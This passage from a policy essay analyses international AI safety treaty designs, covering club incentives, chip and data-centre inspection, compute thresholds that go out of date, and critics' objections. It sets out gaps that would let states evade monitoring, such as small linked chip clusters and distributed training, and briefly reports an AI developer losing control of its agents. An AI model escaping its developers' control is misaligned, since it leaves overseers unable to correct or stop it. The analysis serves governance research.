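| Small host country | US allies without the US | 10 | 4 | Stay out |
| China | The US and its allies | 10 | 5 | Stay out |
| United States | Its allies | 10 | 5 | Stay out |

A small country that hosts data centres imports all its advanced chips and sells computing power mainly to foreigners, so a group of treaty members that includes the United States can make those data centres nearly worthless. Without the United States, the group has much less to threaten the country with.

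The allies have some leverage over the United States. American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan, which in turn depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Netherlands is an American ally, so neither is likely to cut off American companies over AI safety.

China is a harder case because the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so threatening to do so would add little. Offering to supply them could work better. If access to those chips were worth 8 to China, joining would be worth 8 and staying out only 5. Scher and colleagues include a similar offer in their draft. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. The United States would then be selling its main rival the chips it now withholds,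 and would depend on inspectors to prevent their misuse.

A club is also less stable for AI than for climate change, because the gain from staying out can grow as other countries join. A country outside a climate club saves money on energy, but that gain does not grow much as membership rises, whereas the last country outside an AI agreement may be the only one still advancing. If that raises its gain from 10 to 20, a penalty of 15 that would once have deterred it is no longer enough, so the last capable holdout can be the hardest to bring in.

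*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal to apply club logic through an international body that certifies countries. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The paper also cites research finding that treaties on trade and finance have worked better than most others. This is only mildly encouraging, since governments may comply with trade treaties mainly because they want the trade.

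A club of countries already controls part of the AI supply chain, though not for safety. In November 2026, the United States and nine other members of its Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily objected in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). If Washington built a safety club from the same members, China would have reason to doubt that good behaviour would ever get it admitted.

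### A partnership of middle-sized economies

In *Access is Not Safety* (August 2026), Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that other countries could also prepare for an American or Chinese refusal by building their own frontier models. On 2 June, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to its Mythos 5 model, which can find flaws in important software. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department's order ended that access. A country like Sweden can either depend on such models, or limit its use of them and fall behind. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want Sweden and similar countries to pool their chips, electricity, researchers and data instead.

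Distributed training, in which data centres in several places train the same model, would help them do this. But it would not give them more chips, and Europe has only about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States. Nobody has yet demonstrated its newest methods at the scale of the largest models.

The partnership would make its members less afraid of a country that stays out, though it would not restrain that country. A government with a good AI model of its own could more easily refuse American terms or exclude unsafe American products. But the partnership would also add another developer to the race, which makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of AI competition. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default. The partnership also conflicts with the proposal by Scher and colleagues to restrict research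 on distributed training, which could let a country train a forbidden model outside its monitored data centres.

| Design | What happens if a capable country refuses |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' ban | It loses access to chips, then faces sanctions and possibly attack |
| Conditional treaty | Nothing specified |
| Wagman's pact | The pact fails if the US or China refuses |
| Threatened sabotage | Rivals may disable its AI projects |
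| Exclusion from markets | It loses trade, which may or may not outweigh its gain |
| Partnership of middle-sized economies | Members depend on it less, but it carries on |

### What inspectors can count, and what they miss

All the designs except the partnership depend on knowing what other countries are doing. Monitoring would naturally start with chips, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. *International Agreements on AI Safety* ranks customs and financial records as the most feasible source of evidence, followed by satellite and other remote monitoring, then inspections, then monitoring devices built into the chips.

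| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and bank records | Who bought chips | Smuggled chips and incomplete records of older sales |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the large data centres are | Small sites, and what any site is doing |
| Chip counts | Whether registered chips have gone missing | Chips that nobody registered |
| Inspection inside data centres | Whether the chips are training a model | Other sites, and dangerous work by finished models |

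Chip counts work best for big sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. China also has a growing chip industry, and foreigners could not count the chips it makes without China's cooperation.

The exemption for small groups of chips is a further weakness. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups, costing about $50 million, could reach it in roughly a week if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. In practice, slow connections would delay the work considerably. The draft forbids linking the groups, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to find 100 small rooms in different buildings.

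Inspectors can learn a good deal from a data centre's network traffic, because chips that are training a model together exchange much more data than chips that are answering users' questions. For the same reason, slow cables between chips can make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to check that it produced the declared results. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar monitoring at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras. But Scher and colleagues think tamper-resistant devices for monitoring chips remotely are two to five years away, so until then people would have to be at the sites.

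Inspection is much worse at detecting what a finished model is doing. To an inspector, a thousand copies of a model designing its successor may look much like a thousand copies answering customers. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. It matters more now that AI does a growing share of AI research, which is why Amodei wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself. A treaty that covered only training would leave part of that process unregulated.

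### How a fixed compute limit goes out of date

Compute thresholds are popular because a government can decide before training starts whether a rule applies. GCSP reports that South Korea, China and the drafters of an American bill have settled on figures near 10²⁶ operations to identify the most powerful models. It favours an international reference point of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence of a model's exceptional abilities. The Strategic Foresight Group, the think tank that proposed the idea, says this could work if governments reviewed the figure as algorithms improved.

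That figure is already too high to be used alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only to models above the threshold that also had exceptional abilities would have missed them. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models were usually too high, so outsiders could not have reliably told which models the rule covered.

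The threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given ability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

The table below applies this to an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. It uses Scher and colleagues' figures for the speed and price of H100s, and assumes that training lasts 100 days and that chips don't get cheaper.

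| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,700 | $365 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,950 | $61 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 325 | $10 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 | $1.7 million |

If the limit stays at 10²⁶ operations, developers can train increasingly capable models without breaking it. After one year, they can stay just under the limit and train a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations at the start, and after three years, one that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁸.

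Governments could instead lower the limit each year to keep the same ability out of reach, but then more countries could afford to break it. Few governments would spend $365 million on chips for one forbidden model, but almost any government could find $1.7 million, as could many companies and universities. By then the chips would also fit in a site too small for intelligence agencies to find easily. Mutual restraint depends only on the countries able to build such a model, and within three years that could be nearly all of them. A small country's dissent is harmless today but could then defeat the limit.

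Three things could slow this down. Skilled people are scarcer than chips, and the head of an Amazon AI laboratory estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Progress may also be slower than sixfold. At the older threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the same ability would still take about 430 chips after three years. Finally, a treaty that stopped large training runs and research on algorithms would presumably slow the gains. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, though they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea.

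More frequent reviews would help as well. At sixfold a year, a limit that governments review annually is six times too loose by the next review, while one they review every two months is only about 35 per cent too loose. Tests of what a model can do would catch efficient models that a compute limit misses, but they require a model that is at least partly trained. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on a country's total stock of AI chips may last longer than a limit on any single training run.

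### The case against a treaty

Some critics think that even a well-designed treaty would be a mistake. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that countries cheat when their security is at stake, and that the United States would restrict itself while authoritarian rivals caught up. Nuclear weapons inspectors can look for rare materials and large equipment, but AI inspectors would need access to models, data and code that companies and governments are very unlikely to give them. People also disagree, even within one country, about what "safe" AI means.

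The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the first point, and the arithmetic above supports their warning that advanced AI is quickly becoming cheaper to build. Their point about the meaning of safety is weaker, because it applies to treaties that promise fairness or respect for human rights but not to a limit on training compute, which requires no agreement about values. Cheating by one country also doesn't necessarily leave the others defenceless, since they can stop complying if they find out soon enough.

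McBride and Thierer also assume that staying ahead is a safe alternative. This is reasonable if the main danger is a hostile country with better AI. But an American company could lose control of its own model while well ahead of China, as OpenAI briefly did with its agents in July.

A more serious objection to the strictest designs is that they concentrate power. A government that tracks chips, approves training runs and monitors researchers could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this, but reply that it would be worse for perhaps one to ten people to control the first superintelligence, which they expect to happen otherwise. That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon and thinks people could control it. Someone who doubts either would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

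The draft would also concentrate power in a few governments. The United States and China could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, and they could add members to the council but would not have to. India's objection to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that it privileges five countries, would apply here too, though the draft would privilege only two at first. A larger council might make the treaty fairer, but the draft's consensus rule would give every new member a veto.

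### Whether a treaty has to wait for a disaster

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House called enforceable agreements politically untenable for Washington and Beijing, but they think a crisis could change that. Their paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, points out that the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. Governments responded best where institutions and monitoring already existed.

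Wilkinson and colleagues therefore advise governments to draft treaties now, in separate parts that they could adopt quickly, and to agree beforehand on which risks are unacceptable. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers, and developers to have a tested way to shut models down. The staged version of Scher and colleagues' plan starts with similarly modest steps, such as declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

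The Hugging Face intrusion came four months after the Chatham House paper and led to declarations and talks, but no limits. This fits the theory if the damage was too small. But the theory is hard to test, because its supporters can say the damage was too small whenever a crisis fails to produce a treaty.

COVID-19 was large enough, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to it as a warning. Governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and by then the United States had left the negotiations. Even if a disaster makes governments more willing to act, it may not persuade the most important one to join.

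An AI disaster might also be impossible to recover from, or it might lead rival countries to blame each other and race harder. If governments do prepare a treaty in advance, its rules for countries that stay out need particular care, because frightened governments might otherwise start with air strikes, which Scher and colleagues would use only as a last resort.
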